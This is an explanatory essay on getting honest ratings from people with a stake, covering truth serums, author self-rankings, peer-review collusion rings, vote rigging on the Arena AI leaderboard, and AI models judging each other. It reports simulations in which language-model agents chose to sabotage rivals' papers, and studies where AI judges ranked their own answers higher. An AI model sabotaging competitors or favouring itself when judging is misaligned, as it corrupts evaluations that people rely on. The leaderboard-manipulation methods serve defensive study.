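The payments more than doubled accuracy when the grant was at stake. A rough calculation suggests that paid people with a reason to lie were more accurate than unpaid people without one. If the accuracy of unpaid rankings without stakes is 100, stakes lower it to about 68, and doubling that gives about 136. The calculation is rough because the drop of about a third is an average over paid and unpaid groups. The payments also doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, so they probably worked partly by making people think harder, not just by stopping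 them from lying.

Making the rankings public doubled their accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had little effect when the grant was at stake. One possible reason is that friends and relatives could see who had helped them. Publishing the rankings to shame liars may also put pressure on honest raters.

Probably few participants worked through the scoring formula. The rest may simply have trusted that honesty would pay. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) found that truthful answers did maximise respondents' expected payments under the truth serum, given some assumptions about the data. Lehmann's (2024) review of such methods suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

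Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the main findings. They found a minor coding error that affects the estimates in one table but not the conclusions. The results also held when they treated outliers differently and when they divided the entrepreneurs into quarters instead of thirds. This makes it more credible that neighbours can spot good businesses, but it does not show that payments would work as well elsewhere, since the data come from the same experiment.

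A study in Ghana may help to answer that. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, asked 333 owners of small firms to make predictions about each other, with and without resources at stake, and are testing two ways of discouraging misreports. They had not reported the experiment's results by March 2026. The participants were not neighbours, and only 14% of them knew each other before the support programme. They talked in groups of six, for 20 minutes at a time, before ranking each other. If favours to friends were the main problem in India, there should be less misreporting in Ghana, though the raters may also know less about each other.

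### Authors who rank their own papers

Another way to get honest information from people with a stake is to ask them only about their own work. An author with several papers at a conference usually knows which is best and can compare them without judging rivals. The Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su introduced in 2021, uses this knowledge to correct the reviewers' scores.

Each author ranks their own papers. If the reviewers' average scores are $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the organiser replaces them with the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ that minimise

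$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2$$

among all scores that follow the author's ranking. Suppose the reviewers give paper A a 7 and paper B a 5. If the author says that A is better, the scores stay as they are. If the author says that B is better, both papers get a 6. The total is 12 in either case, so an author cannot raise all of their scores by lying.

A false ranking disagrees with the reviewers more often than a true one, so it tends to push the author's scores closer together. Whether this hurts the author depends on what they want. Su proved that honesty is the best strategy if the author knows the true order, reviewers make the same kinds of errors on all the papers, and the author's benefit is a sum $\sum_i U(r_i)$ with U convex. Convexity means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. An author who hopes for a best-paper prize has this kind of benefit, because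 going from 7 to 8 matters more to them than going from 5 to 6.

An author who wants as many acceptances as possible does not fit it. Suppose the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, and the reviewers give A an 8 and B a 5. If the author truthfully ranks A first, only A gets in. If the author ranks B first, both papers receive the average score of 6.5 and get in.

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, asked authors in 2023 to rank their own papers but did not use the rankings in its decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that using the rankings would have reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17, or by 15%, for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors with 17 papers each. They measured error against the score that a paper could expect from reviewers in general, so the method removes some of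 the luck in the choice of reviewers but not the prejudices that reviewers share.

The 2023 experiment shows that authors know something useful about their papers, but it cannot show that they would report it honestly when the rankings count. This was one of the main objections when several groups of statisticians and computer scientists discussed the work in 2026. Some raised the problem of acceptance thresholds. Others pointed out that authors may favour papers on which they are the first author, or that a senior researcher may want to help a student who is about to graduate. Authors could also learn from year to year how to exploit the method, or submit weak papers just to have more to rank.

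The critics also thought the method unfair to people with few papers, because it helps more when rankings are longer and only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had submitted more than one paper. Su and colleagues reply that 77% of the papers had at least one author with multiple submissions. They also propose splitting long lists by topic and correcting the scores within each part. This raises the error for the two authors with 17 papers from 1.00 to 1.35, but lowers it for those with two papers from 2.17 to 2.10.

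Su and colleagues accept that authors' incentives may differ from those the theory assumes. Their main answer is to use the corrected scores to decide which papers need a closer look, rather than to accept or reject them automatically. This weakens the incentive to lie, because authors can't easily predict the outcome of a closer look. ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, used the corrected scores in its decision-making and ran a randomised experiment alongside. This should provide the first evidence of how authors behave when their rankings can affect decisions.

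### When a payment is large enough

A reward works on self-interested raters only if it exceeds what they can gain by lying. Suppose a lie raises the chance of winning a prize worth V by Δ, either for the rater or for a friend whose gain the rater values as much as their own. If honest raters earn t more on average than liars, honesty pays only if

$$t>\Delta V.$$

In the truth-serum example, an impressed reviewer earns 0.15 points more by saying yes than no, but an unimpressed reviewer earns only 0.0375 points more by saying no than yes. The table shows how much money each point must be worth to deter a lie that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. It also shows the organiser's resulting average cost per honest report, at 1.68 points each.

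| Prize | Gain from lying | Lie to deter | Value of a point | Average payment per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | Sabotage of a good proposal | $33 | $56 |
| $100 | $5 | False praise for a friend | $133 | $224 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | Sabotage of a good proposal | $33,333 | $56,000 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | False praise for a friend | $133,333 | $224,000 |

Deterring false praise would cost the organiser more than twice the prize for each report. The organiser could recover most of this money by charging every rater a fixed fee, since the incentive depends only on the difference in payment between an honest report and a lie. But an honest rater sometimes scores badly by chance and would then owe the organiser money, which few grant applicants would accept. Raters who are better informed than those in the example need smaller payments, but the payments still have to grow in proportion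 to the prize. The same is true for people paid to compare AI responses who want a particular result.

In India, payments averaging $1.70 were enough to improve rankings that affected a $100 grant. By the formula, a payment of that size offsets the benefit of a lie that raises somebody's chance of winning by at most 1.7 percentage points. The actual increase may not have been much larger, because each participant was one of about five raters and a high rank brought only extra lottery tickets. Many participants may also have preferred to be honest and needed only a small reason to refuse a friend. Assuming the same of researchers competing for $100,000 would be risky, since a gain of 1.7 percentage points is then worth $1,700.

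NSF's bonus avoids part of this problem because it consists of places in the ranking. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that the organiser then doesn't need to know how much a grant is worth to each applicant, and that the bonus automatically becomes more valuable as the grant grows. But the organiser can't make the bonus much larger than two places without funding good forecasters ahead of people with better proposals.

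## Collusion and favours between raters

Raters can still help each other under impartial rules, which only stop them from helping themselves. Suppose an organiser splits six people into two groups, with A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. Everyone nominates one person from the other group, and the person with the most nominations in each group wins a prize. The table compares honest nominations with a deal in which A and D nominate each other.

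| | Nominations by A, B and C | Nominations by D, E and F | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | E, E, D | B, A, B | B and E |
| A and D trade | D, E, D | A, A, B | A and D |

Neither A's nor D's nomination can affect who wins in their own group, so neither could gain alone, but together they both win. If they make the deal before the organiser draws the groups at random, it fails only if they land in the same group, which happens 40% of the time.

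A rule can prevent such deals only by ignoring almost everything the raters say. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that resists coalitions can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1) of the top support when it awards one prize among n people. For k prizes, the limit rises only to k/(n − 1). With ten prizes and 100 people that is 10.1%, while choosing the winners at random guarantees 10%. The limit holds even if the rule only has to resist coalitions of two.

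Organisers therefore have to make deals harder to carry out, or detect them afterwards. Some raters do favours without a deal, as when entrepreneurs in India ranked their relatives higher.

### Rings in computer science

The best-known account of a collusion ring, a group of raters who agree to favour each other's work, is a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM* by the computer scientist Michael Littman. At an AI conference that he does not name, a group of researchers told each other the titles of their papers, although reviewers were not supposed to know who had written them. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid for each other's papers (told the conference they would like to review them), sometimes from duplicate accounts, then wrote very positive reviews. Colluders occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers, and some colluders changed their own names in the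 reviewing system during discussions.

The programme chairs who investigated the ring have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Littman says he has no reason to doubt their conclusions, but one case cannot show how common rings are.

More recently, reviewers have begun to look for partners publicly. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes posts on social platforms in which reviewers propose a trade to strangers, where each bids to review the other's paper and gives it a high score if assigned it. In August 2026, AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its community that it had received reports and evidence of such coordination, and threatened penalties ranging from rejecting papers to bans of several years.

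### Why strangers might keep their word

A deal between strangers looks unlikely to work. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, a dishonest review takes effort and risks a penalty but doesn't help the reviewer's own paper, which depends on the partner's review. Xing and Brian show that if the two deal with each other only once, both do best to review honestly, however valuable a publication is. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to bid or even reply to the post.

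They argue that repetition makes the deals work. Major conferences have deadlines every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and members of an online group can remember who kept their promises. Let b be the value of a favourable review to the author, e the effort of writing one, s the expected penalty and c the cost of using up a bid. Let ρ be the chance that a bid leads to the assignment, and δ the weight that partners give to the next round, which is lower if the partnership may end. If partners never forgive a betrayal, the deal holds when

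$$\delta\rho b\ \ge\ \rho(s+e)+c.$$

The left side is the expected favour in the next round, and the right side is the expected loss from doing one's part in this round.

Suppose that the penalty is equivalent to losing 10% of b, each bid is equivalent to losing 5%, and half of the bids succeed. If the effort of writing a convincing review by hand is equivalent to losing 40% of b, δ has to be at least 0.6. If a language model cuts that effort to 8%, δ only has to be at least 0.28. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the same drop in effort raises the share of reviewers who could sustain a deal from 68% to 92%. They had no data on penalties or on how long partnerships last, so the direction of this change is more credible than its size.

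Betrayal may also be easier to detect in the model than in practice. Reviews are anonymous, so a colluder who reviewed a partner's paper honestly can claim never to have received it, unless partners show each other their assignments.

### Keeping allies apart

An obvious defence is to forbid two people from reviewing each other's papers. For its 2027 conference, AAAI forbids this in the main assignment when each has bid for the other's paper, and heavily penalises such pairings otherwise. Three people can get around such a ban if the first reviews the second's paper, the second reviews the third's, and the third reviews the first's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) therefore studies assignments without short cycles like this one. Such assignments are hard to compute in general but can be found in practice.

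The ban is weak even against colluding pairs. In the simulation by Xing and Brian, it lowered the share of successful bids between partners only from 31% to 26%. Often only one of the two gets the other's paper anyway, and the partner whose paper was reviewed can return the favour at a later conference.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, instead limit the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Let $S_{rp}$ be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and $x_{rp}$ the probability that r gets p. Their method chooses the probabilities that maximise

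$$\sum_{r,p}S_{rp}\,x_{rp}\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{rp}\le Q_{rp},$$

where the organiser sets the caps $Q_{rp}$. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and each reviewer's to no more than their workload. A lottery then draws an actual assignment that gives every pair its chosen probability and always respects the workloads.

If a paper needs one review and its two best-matched reviewers have similarities of 1 and 0.8, capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned the paper at 50% lowers the expected similarity from 1 to 0.9. In a reconstruction of the whole ICLR 2018 conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. The cap applies regardless of reviewers' bids or motives, so it also limits one-sided favours and attempts to review a paper in order to get it rejected.

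But capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned a particular paper protects much less against a group. If four allies each have a 50% chance of getting the paper, and the draws are independent, at least one of them gets it 94% of the time.

AAAI used a capped and randomised assignment for its 2026 conference, which had 22,495 papers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, report that this method kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality in the first phase. It created no cases in which two people bid for and reviewed each other's papers, whereas the old method would have created 950. Bids still strongly affected assignments, and more than half of the reviewers who made a positive bid received only papers they had bid for. The reports of bidding pacts for the 2027 conference came later, so the new method did not stop people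 from trying to collude.

Randomisation may also make it harder for strangers to trust each other. A partner who never gets the paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the most sophisticated colluders get the paper they want 67% of the time without randomisation. To keep the risk of dropping an honest partner through bad luck below 10%, they have to tolerate three misses in a row. They can tolerate up to five before a partner benefits from not bidding. With randomisation the success rate falls to 31%, so they would have to tolerate seven misses, but the maximum is still five, so no rule for ending the partnership works. This applies only to strangers, because old friends can trust each other without such a rule.

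### How often allies meet

Li and colleagues, whose simulated conference showed how tying access to reviews encourages sabotage, also calculate how the size of a conference affects collusion. Suppose each paper gets R reviews, its author has m allies, and there are A people in the pool. If the organiser assigns reviewers at random, the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers is

$$E=\frac{Rm}{A-1}.$$

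The chance that at least one reviewer is an ally is at most E, the exposure index, and at least $1-e^{-E}$. With four reviews per paper, a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000 has an E of 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.76%. The ring's gain in acceptances is only about a third of this figure, because even a top score from an ally often leaves the decision unchanged.

Bidding removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π before it fills the remaining places at random, the chance of meeting an ally is at least

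$$1-(1-\pi)^m,$$

which does not depend on A. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that were accepted because of collusion in simulations with 10,000 reviewers.

| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

If each bid has a 30% chance of success, an author with 19 allies can expect 5.7 successful bids for a paper with only four reviewers, so allies often take most or all of the places. About 27% of papers are accepted without any help, which means nearly all of the larger ring's papers get in.

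Li and colleagues matched the honest version of their model to public figures from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. For example, two independent committees would disagree on 27% of the model's papers, compared with 23% in a real experiment in 2021. There are no such figures for rings, so they had to assume how colluders behave and how often bids succeed. They assume that allies always give the top score, and that a dishonest review has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a two-round suspension. The 71% depends on these assumptions. A 30% success rate is not extreme, though, since simple bids between partners succeeded 31% of the time in Xing and Brian's simulation.

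To keep a ring of 20 from being assigned to review more than 10% of its own papers, a conference would have to grant less than 0.55% of members' bids on each other's papers. The organiser doesn't know who the members are, so the cap would have to apply to everybody. Each paper's four reviews would then have to be spread over at least 727 possible reviewers. A large conference may have that many competent reviewers in a broad field such as computer vision, but not in a narrow speciality. Li and colleagues leave the question of how much the cap would reduce match quality to future work.

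Even without bids, a large conference is safe only if it draws each paper's reviewers from a large pool. If only 100 people can judge a paper and 20 of them form a ring, random assignment gives a member's paper at least one ally as a reviewer 58% of the time. Small contests have the same problem. In NSF's pilot, with groups as small as 25 and seven reviews per proposal, an applicant with one ally had up to a 29% chance of getting that ally as a reviewer.

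Abolishing bids would not fully prevent collusion either. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah show in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2025) that colluders can also exploit the software that compares texts to match reviewers to papers.

Some simpler measures help a little. In the model by Li and colleagues, discarding each paper's highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a ring's advantage in a pool of 50. But cutting the number of reviews per paper from four to two, with bidding, raised the success rate of a ring of five from 30% to 46%.

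### Why rings also sabotage outsiders

A reviewer who sabotages a rival's paper cannot choose which paper takes its place. If |Q| rejected papers are equally likely to take it and q of them belong to the reviewer, the expected gain is q/|Q| of an acceptance. In a ring of k people with q rejected papers each, a member who cares equally about all of the ring's papers gains kq/|Q|, at the same risk of an audit. In the earlier example with 7,500 rejected papers, a ring of 20 with one rejected paper each raises the gain from 1/7,500 to 1/375. The gain per sabotaged paper is still small, but each member can sabotage several.

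Sabotage also does more damage if a low score reduces the number of papers a rival may submit later. Li and colleagues found that sabotage lowered the total value of accepted papers by 13.5% under such a rule, compared with 1.5% under a fixed limit. Sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged because colluders distort the scores of only a few papers.

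Li and colleagues also ran 90 smaller simulations in which language models made the decisions. Fifty agents submitted and reviewed papers for ten rounds, and some versions included two rings of five agents each. The prompts explained the rules and payoffs and listed sabotage as an option. The table shows how often reviewers used that option under a fixed submission limit.

| Model | Outside the rings | Ring members, counting allies' papers | Ring members, counting only their own |
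|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

The effect in the last column is the most surprising, because an agent that counts only its own papers gains nothing extra from being in a ring. An agent that simply calculated its best option did not show this effect. Li and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards one's own group, previously found in language models. The wording of the prompt could also explain it. Ring members were told that they belonged to an "informal alliance", which may have influenced how the model behaved. Li and colleagues plan to test other wordings.

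These runs are weak evidence about how much sabotage damages a conference. With DeepSeek, the total value of the accepted papers was 8% higher when sabotage was possible. One likely reason is that authors submitted papers more often, and the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, so it accepted more papers.

### Finding rings

Collusion rings can be hard to detect from bids because honest specialists also bid for each other's papers. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) added artificial rings to two sets of bids, one from a real AI conference and one largely synthetic, and ran several established fraud-detection methods on them. When ten colluders bid for all of each other's papers, the best method's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. If that list also has ten names, more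 than half of them are innocent. Colluders who evaded every method still got to review up to 30% of each other's papers. The methods used only bids and authorship, so adding other information might help.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, found a similar problem in a simulated conference where language models bid for and reviewed 100 artificial papers. One detection method caught 16 of the 18 colluders but flagged 89 of the 140 participants. A stricter method flagged about four participants, three of them colluders, and so missed most of the colluders.

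Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look at results instead of bids. They borrow an idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in which bidders pay for the loss that their presence causes to the others. To find that loss, the auctioneer works out what would have happened without them. Similarly, the method deletes all reviews by a suspected group and recalculates the outcome. It then checks

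- how many of the group's own papers lose their place;
- how much the average scores of other people's papers rise.

A third check looks for unusually strong disagreement among the reviewers of the group's papers. The method compares each result with the results for 200 random groups of the same size, and raises an alarm if fewer than about 1% of those groups look as suspicious.

Rabinovitz and colleagues tested this on scores from ICLR 2021, with simulated assignments and artificial rings. The combined checks became reliable when a ring had about 20 members. They are unlikely to catch the pairs who meet through online posts, and the second check cannot detect a ring that only praises its own members.

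A random group may also be the wrong comparison. Specialists who share a method and review each other's work may sincerely prefer papers that use it. Deleting their reviews would then hurt their own papers more than deleting the reviews of 20 people from unrelated fields. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in simulations with honest reviewers, but those simulations assigned reviewers at random. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look but not punishment.

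### How much harm small rings do

Littman thinks rings threaten the whole system, because honest researchers lose their reason to take part once cheating is common. In most of the simulations, small rings hardly change a conference's overall quality. In Xing and Brian's model, a pair of colluders raises each of their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. If 5% of reviewers use the most effective strategy, 70 honest papers out of about 1,500 lose their places, but the average quality of the accepted papers falls by only 0.002 standard deviations. Most of the papers that change places are close to the cut-off and about equally good.

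Zhou and colleagues also find that collusion has a large effect on a few papers but a small one overall. Colluding bids raised the share of targeted papers reviewed by at least one ally from about 29% to between 72% and 77%, and allies scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. But with a fifth of the authors in collusion rings, the 30 highest-scoring papers still included 22.3 of the 30 best on average, compared with 23.0 when everyone was honest.

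These results are consistent with Littman's concern. The average does not show the loss to researchers whose work was among the 70 rejected papers, and a single rejection can affect a job application. The results also mean that a conference cannot rule out collusion rings from the quality of its accepted papers.

The harm also grows quickly with the size of the ring. In the model by Li and colleagues, one ring in a field of 100 people lowered the total value of the accepted papers by 0.5% when it had ten members and by 14.8% when it had 50. Small rings may grow. When rings of several sizes competed in one field, members of rings of up to five had fewer papers accepted than if nobody had colluded, while members of a ring of 20 gained. When agents could choose as many allies as they liked, they allied with about half their field, and the value of the accepted papers fell by 35%.

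## Ranking AI models when voters or judges have a stake

AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards, where their employees can vote like anyone else. Some researchers have AI models grade each other's answers, so every judge is also being ranked.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors to its website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses it, and its operator earns $100 million a year by selling evaluations. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer's staff have a reason to vote for their own model even when they think the other answer is better.

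### How votes become scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a ten-point lead should win 51.4% of its comparisons with the model behind it. The best-fitting scores are those that predict the right number of wins for every model. If i and j meet $n_{ij}$ times and i wins $w_i$ times in total, then

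$$\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j)=w_i .$$

If every pair of models is compared equally often, the model with the most wins gets the highest score, as in a Borda count. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that leaderboards scored this way share the Borda count's weaknesses.

Suppose voters compare each pair of three models, X, Y and Z, 100 times. Y has two more wins than X, so X's staff switch five of their votes in the comparisons of Y and Z from Y to Z.

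| | Honest votes | After five changes |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 50:50 | 50:50 |
| X against Z | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| Y against Z | 62:38 | 57:43 |
| Wins for X | 110 | 110 |
| Wins for Y | 112 | 107 |
| Wins for Z | 78 | 83 |

Y goes from about five points ahead of X on Arena's scale to about seven points behind, although no vote on X has changed. Barring people from voting on their own employer's model is therefore not enough to make the ranking impartial, just as barring people from voting for themselves is not enough to make a prize impartial.

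Changing votes between X and Y would be more efficient, because each change gives X a win and takes one from Y, but such votes are scarce on a large leaderboard. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that with more than 190 models, any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Almost all the votes an employee could cast are on other companies' models.

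### Separating voters by employer

A partition rule would let X's staff vote only where they cannot affect X's place. In the example, they could not vote at all, because all three pairs affect X's place. The simplest impartial rule is to ignore votes from anyone who works for a company on the leaderboard. If these employees cast 1% of the votes, ignoring those votes widens the margins of error by only about 0.5%.

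An organiser who values the staff's expertise could keep some of their votes by dividing the companies into two groups and letting each company's staff compare only models from the other group. Outsiders' votes alone would decide which ranks go to each group. Staff could then change the order of the other group's models, but not the rank of their own.

Both rules need enough outside votes. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with 1,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly ±22 points, and reducing that to ±5 takes about 18,000 votes. That is feasible for a general leaderboard with millions of votes, but harder for a specialised one, such as one for programming, where many of the competent voters may work for AI companies.

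The organiser also has to know who works for whom. An employee can vote from a private account, and a company can pay somebody else to vote. Investors and enthusiasts have a stake too. A rule that relies on voters declaring their employer would mainly exclude those who answer honestly. This is the same problem as with the biased juror. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets no rule on voters' affiliations.

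### How few votes it takes

Two studies from January 2025 used simulations based on past votes to estimate how many false votes would move the leaderboard. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), about 700 votes were enough to lift the second-ranked model to first place, and about 3,100 were enough to lift the fifth-ranked model there. The simulated manipulators voted only when they thought their target was in the pair, so the 700 votes required about 45,000 conversations. Min and colleagues found that adding hundreds of false votes to a record of 1.7 million could improve a model's rank if the manipulator also voted on other models, as X's staff do in the example.

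A few votes can change the order at the top of the leaderboard because the top models' scores are so close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table on a Chinese technology site, shows the leader at 1507 ± 5 points in early September, based on 27,189 votes, and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4, based on 72,099. By the equation above, and ignoring Arena's adjustments, changing about 80 of the leader's wins into losses, or 0.3% of its votes, would erase the two-point gap. Honest votes can be just as decisive. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change the top ranks, and that rankings based on comparisons of images, web designs and search results were similarly fragile.

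Larger changes take many more votes. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes, and that 10,000 raised some models by 15 to 20 places. The models that moved most easily were just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. These results assume that the manipulator knows which models are being compared, which is harder to find out on a live site.

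Developers can manipulate the ranking even when votes are honest, because they can influence which models and prompts voters see. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, adding up to ten copies of another model raised a target model by as much as 15 places, and so did adding prompts that suited the target. An impartial voting rule prevents neither tactic. A developer can also tune its model to please voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised in this way in April 2025, and the voters may all have been sincere. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

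### What Arena has changed

By January 2025, Arena already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins. It knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records what it has done since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Arena limits the weight of frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the voter tries to find out a model's name (under 4%) |
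| September 2025 | It removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | It applies its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings |
| May 2026 | It corrects for two biases in a new type of vote |

Arena also ignores votes from a mode in which users choose the models by name.

Like audits, these measures make cheating more laborious and may expose it, but a vote that passes the filters still affects the voter's own employer. Arena says it introduced its September 2025 filter to remove arbitrary votes. Someone who votes honestly most of the time and lies about a few close rivals would look much less unusual than someone who votes arbitrarily. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes nearly always help the same model, including votes on other models, but add that this is difficult if many people divide the voting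 among themselves or each falsifies only some votes.

Arena's correction of May 2026 comes closest to dealing with affiliation, although it covers the affiliation of models, not voters. Arena had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons halfway through, which gave an advantage to models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry model that estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores. If Arena knew where voters worked, it could similarly estimate how much they favour their employer's models. Such a term would not help in the three-model example, because X's staff never voted on X.

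Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the ranking formula so that wins by models near the bottom count for less. In their tests, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They have not yet tested how well the new formula protects against false votes.

The top scores remain close. According to IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026. Two other versions of Gemini 4 had 1520 and 1513, and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1511. The models in places seven to ten were within two points of each other, so the seventh should beat the tenth in 50.3% of comparisons. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. A reader who looks at this range will give little weight to a two-point lead, so a manipulator gains less from one.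 But the table still gives every model a separate rank, and a company can advertise a first place without mentioning the range.

False votes may affect Arena's automatic evaluations as well as the public table. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these evaluations launched in July 2026 and rank models using reward models, which are programs trained on users' past votes.

### Models that rank each other

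AI models can judge far more answers than human voters can, and an organiser always knows which answer came from which model. But if the candidates are the only judges, there are no outside votes.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (first released in October 2025), Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, with the authorship hidden. The researchers combined the rankings mainly with the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the order that disagrees with the judges on as few pairs as possible. On a set of general questions, the combined order for a typical question had a correlation of 0.57 with Arena's human ranking, compared with at most 0.37 for any single judge. Averaged over whole sets of school-level maths problems and creative writing tasks, the correlation was above 0.9. Because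 the study ranked only six models, these high correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem.

On the general questions, every model ranked itself higher than the others ranked it, by an average of 0.43 places. The gap was as large as 0.9 places for Claude 3.5 Haiku and only 0.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On maths questions, two of the six models ranked themselves lower than their peers did.

The Kemeny–Young method removes most of this self-preference. A judge's opinion of its own answer is one of six opinions on each pair, so it matters only if the others are closely divided. If two models each favour themselves, their opinions on that pair cancel out. Including the self-rankings changed most models' combined ranks by less than 0.15 places, but it improved the rank of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o by about 0.3. On maths questions this changed the winner, as the average ranks of the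 top two models show (lower is better).

| | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rank it gave itself | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| Rank its peers gave it | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Combined, with self-rankings | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Combined, without self-rankings | 2.51 | 2.33 |

Excluding self-rankings moves first place from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet rated itself unusually harshly in maths, so its self-ranking did not offset GPT-4o's. Combining the rankings therefore reduces the effect of self-preference but does not replace excluding self-rankings, which has almost no downside.

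### Twelve models as authors, candidates and judges

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) left self-ratings out of its ranking from the start. In January 2026, 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and graded every answer from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the answers in random order. The final ranking used 55,440 peer ratings. Most models graded their own answers higher than their peers did, although a few showed no gap or gave themselves lower grades.

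The researchers checked the grades' accuracy by running the same procedure on questions with known answers. On a test of common misconceptions, the peers' grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of correct answers, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. The evidence is weaker for the questions the models had written themselves. One researcher graded a sample of 540 answers, and those grades had a correlation of only 0.52 with the models' grades.

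Margalit and colleagues point out that leaving out self-ratings does not make the ranking impartial. A judge can still lower the scores of all its rivals, as a student can by giving every essay a zero. In this ranking, it can lower them by up to 0.64 points if their answers deserve an 8. Hiding the names does not prevent this, and a judge that is merely strict benefits in the same way.

An organiser can correct for strictness by comparing each grade with the judge's usual grades. When Margalit and colleagues tried two such corrections, no model moved by more than two places and the top five stayed in the same order, so honest differences in strictness had done little harm. But as in peer grading, the correction would not stop a judge from marking down the best answers and raising weak ones.

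Another approach is to give better judges more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number $\gamma_k$ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

If model i is one point better than model j, a judge with $\gamma_k=2$ prefers i 88% of the time, and one with $\gamma_k=0.5$ only 62%. The method estimates the judges' weights and the models' scores together, so it doesn't need to be given correct answers. It brought rankings closer to human preferences, especially when some judges were much noisier than others. Treating all judges alike can bias the scores, and more data can then make a wrong ranking look more certain, because the margins of error shrink around the biased estimates.

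But $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply a judge distinguishes between models, relative to the judges' combined ranking, and not whether the judge is honest. A judge that lies about one close rival but agrees with the others on most pairs keeps nearly all its weight. If several judges favour the same company's models, the method may treat their shared preference as a sign of quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues chose this design because they think AI judges rarely behave adversarially, so it should not be expected to protect against judges that do.

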